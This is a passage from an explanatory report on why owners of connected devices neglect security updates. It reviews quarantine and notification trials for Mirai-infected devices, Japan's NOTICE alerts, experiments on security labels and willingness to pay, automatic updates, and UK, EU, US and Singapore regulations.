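Disconnecting a camera takes no technical skill, so quarantine can work even for owners who couldn't find the firmware menu. But the owner loses the use of the camera, and the vulnerability returns when they plug it back in. So when quarantine works, it is only weak evidence that owners can patch.

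About a third of the quarantined customers told the provider they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which does not clean an infected camera. It took five days for 60% of these customers to be free of infection, compared with little more than one day for the other customers. In both groups, 90% were clean within two weeks, partly because many of those who ran a scan also disconnected a device.

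Customers' confidence that they could solve such problems did not predict whether their devices became clean, but in the research on threat and coping messages, people who felt capable were more likely to protect themselves. Quarantine may make confidence less important by giving people a reason to ask for help. About half of the quarantined customers called the provider's help desk, compared with 3 of the 40 who received only an email.

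### Who follows all five steps?

The Mirai trial tracked the infections more closely than the owners' actions. *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) studied both among 177 customers of a Dutch provider and its subsidiary in May and June 2019. The notice asked customers to take five steps: identify the connected devices in their home, change the password on the infected device, restart that device, reset the router to its factory settings and change the router's password.

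The researchers had planned three equal groups, but a mail server failed and the provider's emails never went out. They moved those customers to the control group, which left 59 in quarantine, 16 with an email and 102 with no notice. Two weeks later they interviewed 95 of the 177 by phone, including 50 who had received a notice.

Of these 50, 46 (92%) reported at least one of the five steps, though ten of the 46 had only identified a device. Only 12 (24%) reported all five. Twenty-four of the 50 had changed the device's password, which stops Mirai from getting back in by guessing the old one. Fifteen of the quarantined customers disconnected the device or stopped using it, neither of which was among the five steps.

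According to the paper's statistical model, following all five steps raised the probability of becoming clean by 32% in relative terms, so a 60% chance would become about 79%. The estimate is uncertain (*p* < 0.1), and part of the increase may reflect other effects of the notice, because the model did not control separately for whether a customer had received one. Among the people interviewed, 86% of those with a notice became clean, compared with 51% of those without one.

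Homes with signs of a second kind of malware were 54% less likely to become clean. Although this could mean that these homes had several infected devices, it also makes it more plausible that some homes in the earlier trial only seemed clean.

Rodríguez and colleagues also asked people why they had acted. In the quarantine group, 19 of the 37 who had read the notice said they wanted their internet connection back, and another nine gave both that reason and the importance of a safe internet. Customers whose main reason was a safe internet took about as many steps as those who wanted their connection back. Those who acted because a device was malfunctioning or because they needed the device, or who gave no reason, took 1.9 fewer of the five steps.

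That category was very small, and the people in it had different reasons. Someone who did nothing may also have had no reason to give, so a missing motive could be a result of inaction as much as a cause. The finding is too weak to show that practical motives make people less careful.

### The update that the notice did not mention

Some of the infections in this trial came through a flaw that could be fixed with an update. A version of Mirai was attacking Domoticz, a home-automation program that hobbyists often run on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. About a third of the people interviewed named a Raspberry Pi as the infected device. Domoticz's developers released a fixed version on 9 May 2019.

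Eight of the 45 people who received no notice said they had installed a software update, compared with six of the 50 who received one. The notices led to many more clean-ups, but there is no sign that they led to more patching. Some Domoticz users had found the update themselves. The provider's notice didn't mention updates because the provider couldn't tell which device was infected or whether an update existed for it. Quarantine may make people act quickly, but they can hardly be expected to find an update that the notice doesn't mention.

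Hobbyists are probably better than most owners at dealing with malware, so the compliance figures may be too high for ordinary households. The figures also depend on what people remembered or were willing to admit. In *A Visit to the Crime Scene*, Bouwmeester (2020) followed 17 customers of the Dutch provider KPN who had infected devices, observing by phone or video as they worked through the same kind of five-step list. Even with help, only six completed every step. Most failures involved either not changing the device's password or restarting the router instead of doing a factory reset, as instructed. Someone who had only restarted the router could sincerely tell an interviewer that they had reset it.

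In Bouwmeester's study, three clean-ups failed and there were five reinfections, all within seven weeks. Providers therefore cannot count on the low reinfection rate that Çetin and colleagues found.

### Blocked before anything has happened

An owner quarantined for Mirai already has an infected device, while someone who ignores an update only risks infection. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied a group closer to the second situation. These were 1,688 home customers of a European provider who were running services that attackers could misuse but had not necessarily misused yet.

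Most of these services help devices in the same home find each other, for example to share music, but they also answered requests from the internet. An attacker can send such a service a short request with the return address forged to be the victim's, and the service will send the victim a longer reply. Thousands of these replies can flood a website. The owner of the service is rarely the target, so an owner who considers only their own interests has almost no reason to fix it.

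The provider's routine assigned customers to groups almost at random. It sent notices about these services on only one day a week. It quarantined customers until the free places were full, emailed others while staff had time, and left the rest alone.

By January 2018, 87% of customers who had only been quarantined had fixed the problem, compared with 75% of those who had only received emails and 53% of those who had received no notice. The difference between quarantine and email is unlikely to be due to chance.

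The 53% figure for customers without a notice is almost certainly too high. Nearly 30% of them appeared in the provider's reports only once, compared with fewer than 1% of those who received a notice. Some of these devices may have belonged to visitors, such as a friend's laptop. If we exclude 300 of these customers from the 1,000, and assume that all 300 had counted as fixed, 232 of the remaining 700 fixed the problem, or about a third. Some customers' internet addresses also changed, which made their devices seem to disappear. Both notices were therefore probably more effective than they appear in the raw figures.

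Email seems to have worked much better here than in the Mirai trial. One likely reason is that a restart doesn't change a device's settings, so fewer problems went away by themselves and the effect of a notice was easier to see. The groups were also several times larger.

Of the customers quarantined once, 156 released themselves with the online form, which they could have submitted without fixing anything. Yet 86% of them fixed the problem, compared with 90% of those who asked staff to release them. If filling in the form takes two minutes, an owner who can escape that way has a *K* of only two minutes, too little to justify the ten-minute job in the earlier example. Losing the connection may therefore have worked more by getting customers' attention than by punishing them. But they may also have fixed the problem because they expected the provider to check, or to quarantine them again.

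Other customers, about 16% of everyone who received a notice, understood the request but did not want to change their settings. Some needed those settings to play games with friends, and one would have been unable to watch a home security camera remotely. These owners fit the rational neglect explanation well, because the fix would have taken away something they valued and mainly protected strangers.

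Customers could close the service by changing a setting or disconnecting a device, without installing new firmware, so even this study is not about missed updates. It does show that when their provider tells them about a problem, many owners will deal with it even if it has not yet hurt them.

### Alerts in Japan

Quarantine is unpopular with some customers. In the study of vulnerable services, 11% of those who received a notice complained about the disruption, and nine people threatened to cancel their contracts. In the Mirai study, 22 of the 137 quarantined customers said they couldn't work. The provider pays for the staff and risks losing customers, while most of the benefit goes to strangers, so it faces much the same externality as owners do. Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues, in *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, describe quarantine as effective but costly and hard to scale. Sombatruang,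 Caulfield and colleagues (2022), in *Internet Service Providers' and Individuals' Attitudes, Barriers, and Incentives to Secure IoT*, surveyed 27 Japanese providers and 328 device users and found that security was not a priority for either group.

Japan has tried a gentler approach on a national scale. Its NOTICE programme began in February 2019, after a change in the law allowed a government research institute, NICT, to try easily guessed passwords on other people's devices. When NICT gets in, it tells the internet provider, which identifies the customer and sends an alert. *The Achievements of the NOTICE Project over the Past Five Years* (Eto and Kasama, 2025) reports that NICT was testing about 600 username and password combinations across 112 million internet addresses. NICT passed 61,845 cases to providers in the 2023 financial year.

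The number of devices that NICT could enter through two older login services fell by 32%, from 2,005 in December 2020 to 1,365 in December 2023. We can't tell how much the alerts contributed without a similar group of owners who received none. Newly connected devices kept adding to the total, which could hide some of the alerts' effect, while weak devices also disappear when owners replace them, which could make the effect look larger than it was.

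Since 2024 NOTICE has also looked for devices with vulnerable firmware. Takashima (2026), in *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか* ("Connected devices keep multiplying, so why can't security keep up?"), reports that detections of one Japanese-made router fell from about 6,000 to 2,000 after the manufacturer began distributing fixed firmware and NOTICE began sending alerts. Either could have caused the drop. In another case, a provider for apartment buildings blocked outside access to routers built into the walls. Detections fell to about a tenth, and the residents didn't have to do anything.

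Takashima also reports that when researchers watched people go through an inbox containing a NOTICE alert, only 5% said the alert had caught their attention. Of the others, 53% hadn't noticed it, and 89% of those who had noticed it took it for spam or thought it didn't concern them. Even after reading it, 83% found it suspicious. Takashima does not say how many people took part, but the result agrees with the Mirai interviews, in which half of the emailed customers didn't remember an email. Many owners who ignore an alert have never considered the risk it describes, so we can infer little from their silence about how much they care.

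### A trial that could separate the causes

Quarantine gives owners a notice of the problem that they can hardly miss, and it cuts off their connection until they respond. It also keeps attackers from reaching the infected device, so a camera that restarts during quarantine can't be reinfected with Mirai until the quarantine ends. The trials compared quarantine as a whole with an email or with nothing, so they can't show how much each of these effects contributed.

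*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) shows how researchers can measure the effect of a warning's medium separately from the effect of explaining the threat. In a trial with the operators of vulnerable websites, some received a letter and others an email. Within each group, some messages explained what an attacker could do and others only described the flaw. A control group initially received nothing.

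A provider could separate the parts of quarantine in the same way by adapting the router experiment proposed in the previous section. It would first filter out attacks on all the routers in the trial, so that every group had the same protection. Then it would randomly divide the owners into four groups:

- One group would receive no message for the first two weeks.
- A second group would receive an email with tested directions for the update.
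- A third group would see the same directions on a page that interrupts their browsing, with a button to continue.
- A fourth group would see that page too, but would stay in quarantine until the router had the new firmware.

The researchers would record the firmware version, which a restart can't change. If ignorance is the main obstacle, the email should help those who read it, and the page should help many more. If owners know about the update but don't think it is worth the effort, the page should have little effect and the quarantine a large one. Owners who try to follow the directions but remain in quarantine would be the clearest cases of people who are unable to update.

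Present bias would be harder to identify, because a biased owner and a rationally neglectful one would both respond to losing their connection. To test for it, the provider could tell a fifth group that quarantine will begin in two weeks unless they update, and let them choose an earlier date. As with the deposit suggested in the section on present bias, only owners who expect to keep postponing would have a reason to choose the earlier date.

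In the study of vulnerable services, quarantine did 12 percentage points better than email. If the interruption and the lost connection each accounted for half of that gap, the trial would need about 750 owners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting either effect.

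## Moving the decision: labels in the shop and automatic updates

Messages and quarantine require owners to act on a device they already have, and to act again when the next vulnerability appears. Labels in the shop that help owners choose a device with a long support period can spare them most of these decisions, as can automatic updates.

The five explanations make different predictions about labels. If buyers are unaware of support periods, a label should change what many of them buy. If the risk isn't salient, a label should work while people are looking at it, so it should work especially well in an experiment that makes them look. Present-biased buyers should pay too little for long support, because they pay today and the protection comes later. With a β of 0.7, they would pay at most $14 more for later protection worth $20. Rationally neglectful buyers should pay to protect their own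 household but little or nothing to protect strangers. If buyers are unable to patch their devices, they should value ones that need no work from them, provided they can tell which ones these are.

Automatic updates should help regardless of why owners neglect updates, as long as the manufacturer supplies them. Their success would therefore provide little evidence for any particular explanation.

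### How a choice experiment puts a price on a feature

In a discrete choice experiment, researchers show people several products that differ in price and features and ask which one they would buy. From many such choices, the researchers can calculate how much each feature matters. This avoids asking people directly how much they would pay for security, which many would answer with a figure they have never thought about.

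Suppose the appeal of a camera to a typical buyer is

*V* = 1.2 × *label* − 0.04 × *price*

where *label* is 1 for a camera with a security label and 0 for one without, and *price* is in pounds. In the standard model, the chance that a buyer prefers the first of two cameras is

exp(*V*₁) / (exp(*V*₁) + exp(*V*₂))

If both cameras cost £100, 77% of buyers choose the one with the label. If the labelled camera costs £130 and the other £100, both have a *V* of −4, and half the buyers choose each. The label is therefore worth £30 (1.2 / 0.04), a value calculated from buyers' choices without asking them to state it.

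These numbers are invented, but Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) used this method with 2,918 UK adults in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*. Each person saw one of seven labels and made ten choices for each of two products. Every choice offered three versions of the product, priced at up to 40% above the standard price, and the option of buying none.

The label people valued most promised updates until December 2022, said that the device did not share data with third parties, and included a security icon. The table shows the extra amount people would pay for this label, for the four most effective labels on average, and for better features, such as a sharper picture.

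| Product | Standard price | Most valued label | Average of four labels | Better features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security camera | £100 | £42 | £34 | £48 |
| Smart television | £351 | £91 | £66 | £148 |
| Smart thermostat | £160 | £49 | £36 | £57 |
| Fitness watch | £70 | £25 | £19 | £34 |

These amounts are large, and the £42 for the camera exceeds the largest price difference anyone saw, so it depends partly on the model being right outside the range of the data. The most valued label also combined long support with a promise about privacy, so the experiment can't show how much of the money was for updates.

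People may also have preferred products simply because they had a label. One version of the label listed a support period ending in December 2019 and data sharing with third parties, yet people were still about twice as likely to choose a product with this label as one with no label. They may have assumed that unlabelled products were worse, or not considered what was on the label. Only the worst grade on an A-to-G scale reduced what people were willing to pay, by £3 to £12.

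Careful people were no more influenced by the labels than careless ones. If this is also true in shops, labels could influence buyers who would never look for an update later.

### Six years of updates or a lower price

Morgner, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Security Update Labels*, tested a label that gives only the date until which the manufacturer guarantees updates and how quickly it will fix a newly reported flaw. In their experiment, 1,466 people in Germany chose between fictitious versions of either a home camera or a weather station. The versions differed in support period (none, two years or six years), promised repair time (ten days, 30 days or none) and price (€100 to €160).

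The support period mattered most for both products. It accounted for 31% of the influence on people's choice of camera, compared with 15% for price and 14% for repair time. For the weather station, the figures were 20%, 17% and 16%. These percentages compare the gap between the best and worst option for each feature, so they depend on which options the researchers included. If camera prices had ranged from €50 to €300, price would probably have mattered more.

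In the underlying scores, going from no guarantee to two years of updates added 126 points to a camera's appeal, while cutting its price from €160 to €100 added 81. For the weather station, the two changes added about the same number of points. Taken literally, the scores imply that two years of updates are worth about €60 on a weather station and more on a camera, but Morgner and colleagues caution that their method isn't suited to estimating precise amounts.

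They also asked why a Latin American buyer would pay extra to protect American businesses, given that Mirai used devices in Latin America to attack American internet services. Rational neglect suggests the same objection.

Comparing the two products partly tests whether buyers want updates to protect strangers as well as themselves. A hijacked camera or weather station can flood a website with traffic, but only the camera can film someone's bedroom. Buyers who cared as much about strangers as about themselves should therefore want updates for both. In one round, 6.6% of people chose a particular camera when it came with no guarantee, and 53.4% chose it when it came with six years of updates and repairs within ten days. For a weather station, the same guarantee raised the share only from 9.5% to 32.7%.

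So people wanted protection more when they could imagine being harmed themselves, as rational neglect predicts. Among people choosing between weather stations, 45% were in a group for whom price mattered nearly four times as much as the support period. This group also saw the least risk in the product. But people may not have known that a weather station can be used against strangers. If so, their choices are weak evidence of how much they care about harm to others.

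An honest label can also put people off buying a device. In *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers’ Risk Perception*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues asked 1,371 Americans to imagine buying a smart speaker or smart light bulb. Each person saw three labels, one at a time, each stating one fact, and rated how it changed their perception of risk and their willingness to buy. The study covered 16 kinds of fact but did not measure how much people would pay.

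Automatic updates made people more willing to buy, and a lack of updates made them less willing, though selling data to third parties put them off more. An average repair time of one month made people see more risk and become less willing to buy. The researchers had expected it to reassure them, because an industry guideline recommends that limit for the most serious flaws. Morgner and colleagues similarly found that people disliked a 30-day repair time for cameras. A buyer who has never thought about vulnerabilities may learn from such a promise that the device will have some.

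Most facts also affected people's perception of risk more than their willingness to buy. This fits the earlier evidence that a message can worry people without making them act.

### Simple labels and missing labels

A label with more facts isn't necessarily more useful. Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, had 500 Americans compare light bulbs, cameras and thermostats using four designs:

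- a seal that a product either has or lacks
- a shield with five grades, from bronze to diamond
- a detailed list like the nutrition facts on food
- a rating of up to five locks, with a link to more information

The study measured understanding, speed, acceptance and mental effort, but not willingness to pay. People first thought the detailed labels would help them most, but after using the labels to compare products, they began to favour designs that took less effort. In some cases, extra information made decisions slower and harder without making them noticeably more accurate. The researchers designed the five-lock label themselves, so other teams should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the label's advantages.

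A simple seal can't help someone choose between two products that both have it, even if one will receive updates for two years and the other for eight. A label with a single end date might work better for a buyer who mainly needs to know when the updates will stop.

Under a voluntary scheme, manufacturers with poor security can also leave the label off. Caven and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred unlabelled devices to those with low scores. A manufacturer expecting a low score is therefore better off without a label. Emami-Naeini, who worked on several of these studies, recommended a mandatory label for this reason, according to Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023).

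### When money is at stake

The main objection to these experiments is that nobody bought anything, so it was easy to agree to pay £42 extra. Johnson and colleagues reduced this problem by warning participants that people tend to overstate what they would pay, but the choices were still hypothetical.

The experiments also drew more attention to security than shops do. Morgner and colleagues explained the support period to every participant and tested whether they had understood it. Emami-Naeini and colleagues expected their results to be exaggerated, because shoppers would have many other facts to consider. If people neglect security because little draws their attention to it, these experiments temporarily removed the problem they were supposed to measure.

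In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues tried to give participants a financial stake in their choices. They told 180 Americans about a possible discount coupon for a new $60 device, a smart speaker or a smoke detector. To measure the value of automatic updates, they asked participants to choose between a $35 coupon for a version without updates and a coupon for a version with automatic updates. The second coupon started at $35 and fell in steps of $5 to $10. Participants chose at every step and believed that the researchers would pick one step at random and honour that choice.

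This gives people a reason to answer truthfully. Someone who values automatic updates at $12 should take them when the second coupon is worth $35, $30 or $25, and refuse them when it is worth $20 or less. If they exaggerated that value and accepted at $20, they might give up $15 of discount for something they value at only $12.

People would pay about $12 more for a device with updates than for one without, whether the updates were automatic or manual. They would pay about $6 more for automatic updates than for manual ones. These figures aren't quite consistent, since automatic updates should then be worth about $18 more than none. But each estimate could easily be off by $5, and different people made each comparison.

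The $6 for automatic updates is a plausible price for convenience. If an owner's time is worth $20 an hour, $6 buys about 18 minutes, roughly the time taken by two ten-minute updates over the life of the device. People who gave convenience as their reason may have made a calculation like this, which requires neither bias nor concern for strangers.

People who correctly explained both options in a comparison were willing to pay about $4 more for the safer one than people who explained neither. This supports the unawareness explanation, although people who already cared about security may have known the terms better.

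In a second part of the study, 50 people compared complete labels. They would pay about $34 more for a device with a reassuring label than for one with no information. But they would pay about $23 more for a device with no information than for one whose label showed poor practices, including a lack of updates. Some assumed that an unlabelled device was much like the others on the market. This strongly supports making labels mandatory, because otherwise a manufacturer with poor practices could charge about $23 more by leaving the label off.

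Even this study didn't observe purchases. The device didn't exist, and the researchers paid everyone $10 and explained the deception afterwards. A coupon is also a weaker test than cash, because someone who never uses it loses nothing by choosing carelessly.

### What shoppers bought

Actual sales support the same conclusion, but less clearly. *IoT Market Dynamics* (Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2024) compared a large Dutch online shop's sales of 385 products (cameras, printers, speakers and watches) between 2019 and 2023 with security and privacy ratings from the Dutch consumer association. Among products with the same price, overall quality and customer reviews, those rated about 1.5 points higher out of ten sold 56% more. The difference faded as prices rose.

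But few shoppers could have seen how secure the products were, so something else may explain much of the difference. For example, well-known brands might sell more and also have better security. Without the adjustments for price, reviews and other factors, sales and security ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05). Adjusting for the number of customer reviews is also questionable, because that number is largely a result of sales, and holding a result constant can create a misleading link between its causes.

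Products with complete information about their support period sold 69% more than the model would otherwise predict. This is the closest thing to a real-world test of a support label, but the result is statistically weak (*p* < 0.1), and sellers who fill in every detail may also be better at selling.

Customer reviews can't replace a label. The average star rating had no overall link with the experts' security rating, and products with better ratings for updates had slightly lower star ratings. Vetrivel and colleagues suggest that customers either can't see good update practices or find updates annoying.

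### Updates that need no owner

A label helps with one purchase, but the owner may still have to install every update the manufacturer promised. Automatic updating removes this work, so the owner has nothing to put off and doesn't have to know about a flaw or find the right menu.

Present bias can work in the owner's favour, because the same habit of postponing that leaves manual updates uninstalled also leaves automatic updates running. Suppose switching automatic updates off takes three minutes and would save the owner four minutes of trouble later. An unbiased owner would switch them off, but an owner with a β of 0.7 counts the later saving as only 2.8 minutes and leaves them on.

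Most people seem to leave such settings alone. *Transferring Update Behavior from Smartphones to Smart Consumer Devices* reports that most of the 52 phone users studied outside a German university's dining hall hadn't changed their phone's default update settings. In a follow-up survey of 91 people in Germany, 87% had automatic updates on for their apps. For the operating system, 57% had them on and 19% had them off, while the rest did not send a usable screenshot.

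A good default protects people who have never thought about the risk. Not all of the 52 phone users had decided that updates were important for security. When asked what they regularly did to stay secure, only four mentioned installing updates, even though they had just been asked about them.

### Why some people switch them off

People switched off automatic updates on their phones mainly because they wanted to stay in control or worried about using up mobile data. Some wanted to decide for themselves about updates to the apps they considered important. Others wanted to choose when to update, because they knew from experience that a new version could have faults or lose their data. In the follow-up survey, only people who preferred manual updates said they would wait to hear how an update had worked for others.

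Bad experiences with earlier updates also discourage people from installing new ones, as Vaniea and colleagues found among Windows users. Morgner and colleagues cite other studies with similar results, including one by Mathur and Chetty on automatic updates for phone apps. They add that people usually don't distinguish security updates from other kinds.

Turning off automatic updates can be sensible if they often break things, just as skipping a manual update can. If each of four updates a year has a 2% chance of causing two hours of trouble, the owner loses an average of 9.6 minutes a year, more than the six minutes that updating saved in an earlier example. An owner who installs updates by hand can skip the risky ones, while automatic updating installs those too, along with new features the owner never wanted.

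In the coupon study, 32% of participants preferred manual updates to automatic ones, mostly because they wanted control or did not trust companies to change their devices without asking. "I prefer not to be dictated to," one wrote. Automatic updating gives the manufacturer lasting access to the device. Owners of XCPE television boxes would be wrong to trust the manufacturer with that access, because it had built a backdoor into its own firmware. But a manual update from the same company would be no safer, because very few owners can inspect what they install.

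Habits learned on phones may not help with other devices. In the German survey, people saw imaginary update notices for a phone, a dishwasher, a car and a pair of self-lacing shoes. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the importance of an update at 3.7 for the phone's operating system, 3.1 for the car, 2.3 for the dishwasher and 1.9 for the shoes. One person couldn't imagine "what advantages an updated dishwasher could offer". Many judged an update by the changes they expected to see, and a security repair has no visible advantages.

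About a fifth said they would never install the dishwasher update. But 43% would install it as soon as the notice appeared, slightly more than for the phone update, even though they considered the dishwasher update much less important. They may have minded less about interrupting a dishwasher, since convenience can matter more than how important an update seems. The researchers suggest calling such updates "maintenance", so that owners expect the device to keep working rather than to gain new features.

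### What the law requires

Governments can make manufacturers provide labels, updates and safe settings, so that less depends on what buyers know or will pay for.

The United Kingdom's rules took effect on 29 April 2024. They ban default passwords that are the same on every device, which the original Mirai used to infect devices. Manufacturers must also explain how to report a vulnerability and publish the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. The rules do not set the length of this period, so a manufacturer can comply by announcing a short one. They therefore mainly address unawareness, and rely on buyers to choose devices with longer support.

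The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. Under its timetable, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning of them. Most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027. From then on, manufacturers of new products will have to:

- supply free security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time
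- switch on automatic security updates by default where this suits the product, with an easy way to turn them off or postpone them
- tell buyers the month and year in which support will end
- notify owners when support has ended, and keep security updates separate from new features, where this is technically feasible

These duties address several of the reasons devices go unpatched. Automatic updates by default remove the effort and delay, buyers can see when support ends, and the five-year minimum helps people who would never read a label. Separate security updates should also give owners less reason to turn updates off. But the requirements generally won't apply to products already on the market before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them, so millions of older devices won't get these protections.

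The United States chose a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) announced it in July 2023 and adopted rules for it in March 2024. Products that meet a minimum standard can carry the mark, with a code that buyers can scan for details. UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead the scheme, withdrew in December 2025, which left the FCC needing a replacement.

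Singapore has had a four-level security label for connected devices since October 2020. The lowest level covers basics such as unique default passwords and software updates, and the highest includes tests in which experts try to break in. The label is voluntary for most products, but Wi-Fi routers have had to meet its requirements since 2021. The label lets buyers favor more secure products, and the router requirement keeps the weakest routers off the market.

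A rule about information helps only if the information reaches the shop. In 2020, after the Dutch consumer regulator intervened, sellers in the Netherlands agreed to tell buyers how long smart devices would receive updates. Three years later, Vetrivel and colleagues found complete information on 22% of the relevant product pages at a large Dutch shop and 12% of those at Amazon's Dutch site. Eighteen products had complete information at both shops, but the two shops gave different support periods for every one. Six of Amazon's dates had already passed, and another was 1 January 2099.

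The information had some value where it existed. At the Dutch shop, products with a complete support period averaged 6.4 out of ten for updates in the experts' tests, compared with 5.1 for those with none. But a buyer can hardly compare two cameras when only one shows a date, or trust a date that changes from shop to shop. The Dutch case shows that a disclosure rule also needs someone to check the shops' pages, but it leaves open whether buyers would use labels if every product had an accurate one.

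### What owners still have to decide

Even with good labels and automatic updates, people still have to decide what to buy, whether to leave the updates on, and what to do when support ends.

A label makes the purchase easier, but buyers still have to judge how long they will keep the device. Suppose one router costs $90 and has three years of support, and another costs $120 and has six. If the owner replaces the router when support ends, the first costs $30 a year and the second $20. The $90 router is enough for someone who plans to move in two years and leave it behind. But an owner who expects to replace the router on time and then keeps it for eight years will go five years without support with the first router and two with the second.

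Leaving automatic updates on usually takes no effort, but the owner still needs a notice when support ends, because a device that has always updated silently will look the same after the updates stop.

The last decision, whether to replace a device that no longer gets updates, is the hardest to make easier because replacing a device costs far more than updating it. Suppose a camera has four more years of use and a new one costs $80. Without updates, the old camera has a 2% chance each year of being hijacked, which would cause its owner $100 worth of trouble. Replacing it prevents an average loss of $2 a year, or $8 in total, so an owner who knows this will keep it. Even if strangers lose another $100 in each hijacking, replacing the camera prevents only $16 of harm in total.

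Disconnecting the camera from the internet is cheaper, if it still does something useful offline. Otherwise, the best time to avoid the problem was when the owner bought the camera. If a version with four more years of support had cost $5 more, the $8 of protection for the owner alone would have justified the extra cost. A present-biased buyer with a β of 0.7 would have valued that protection at $5.60 and still paid the extra $5.
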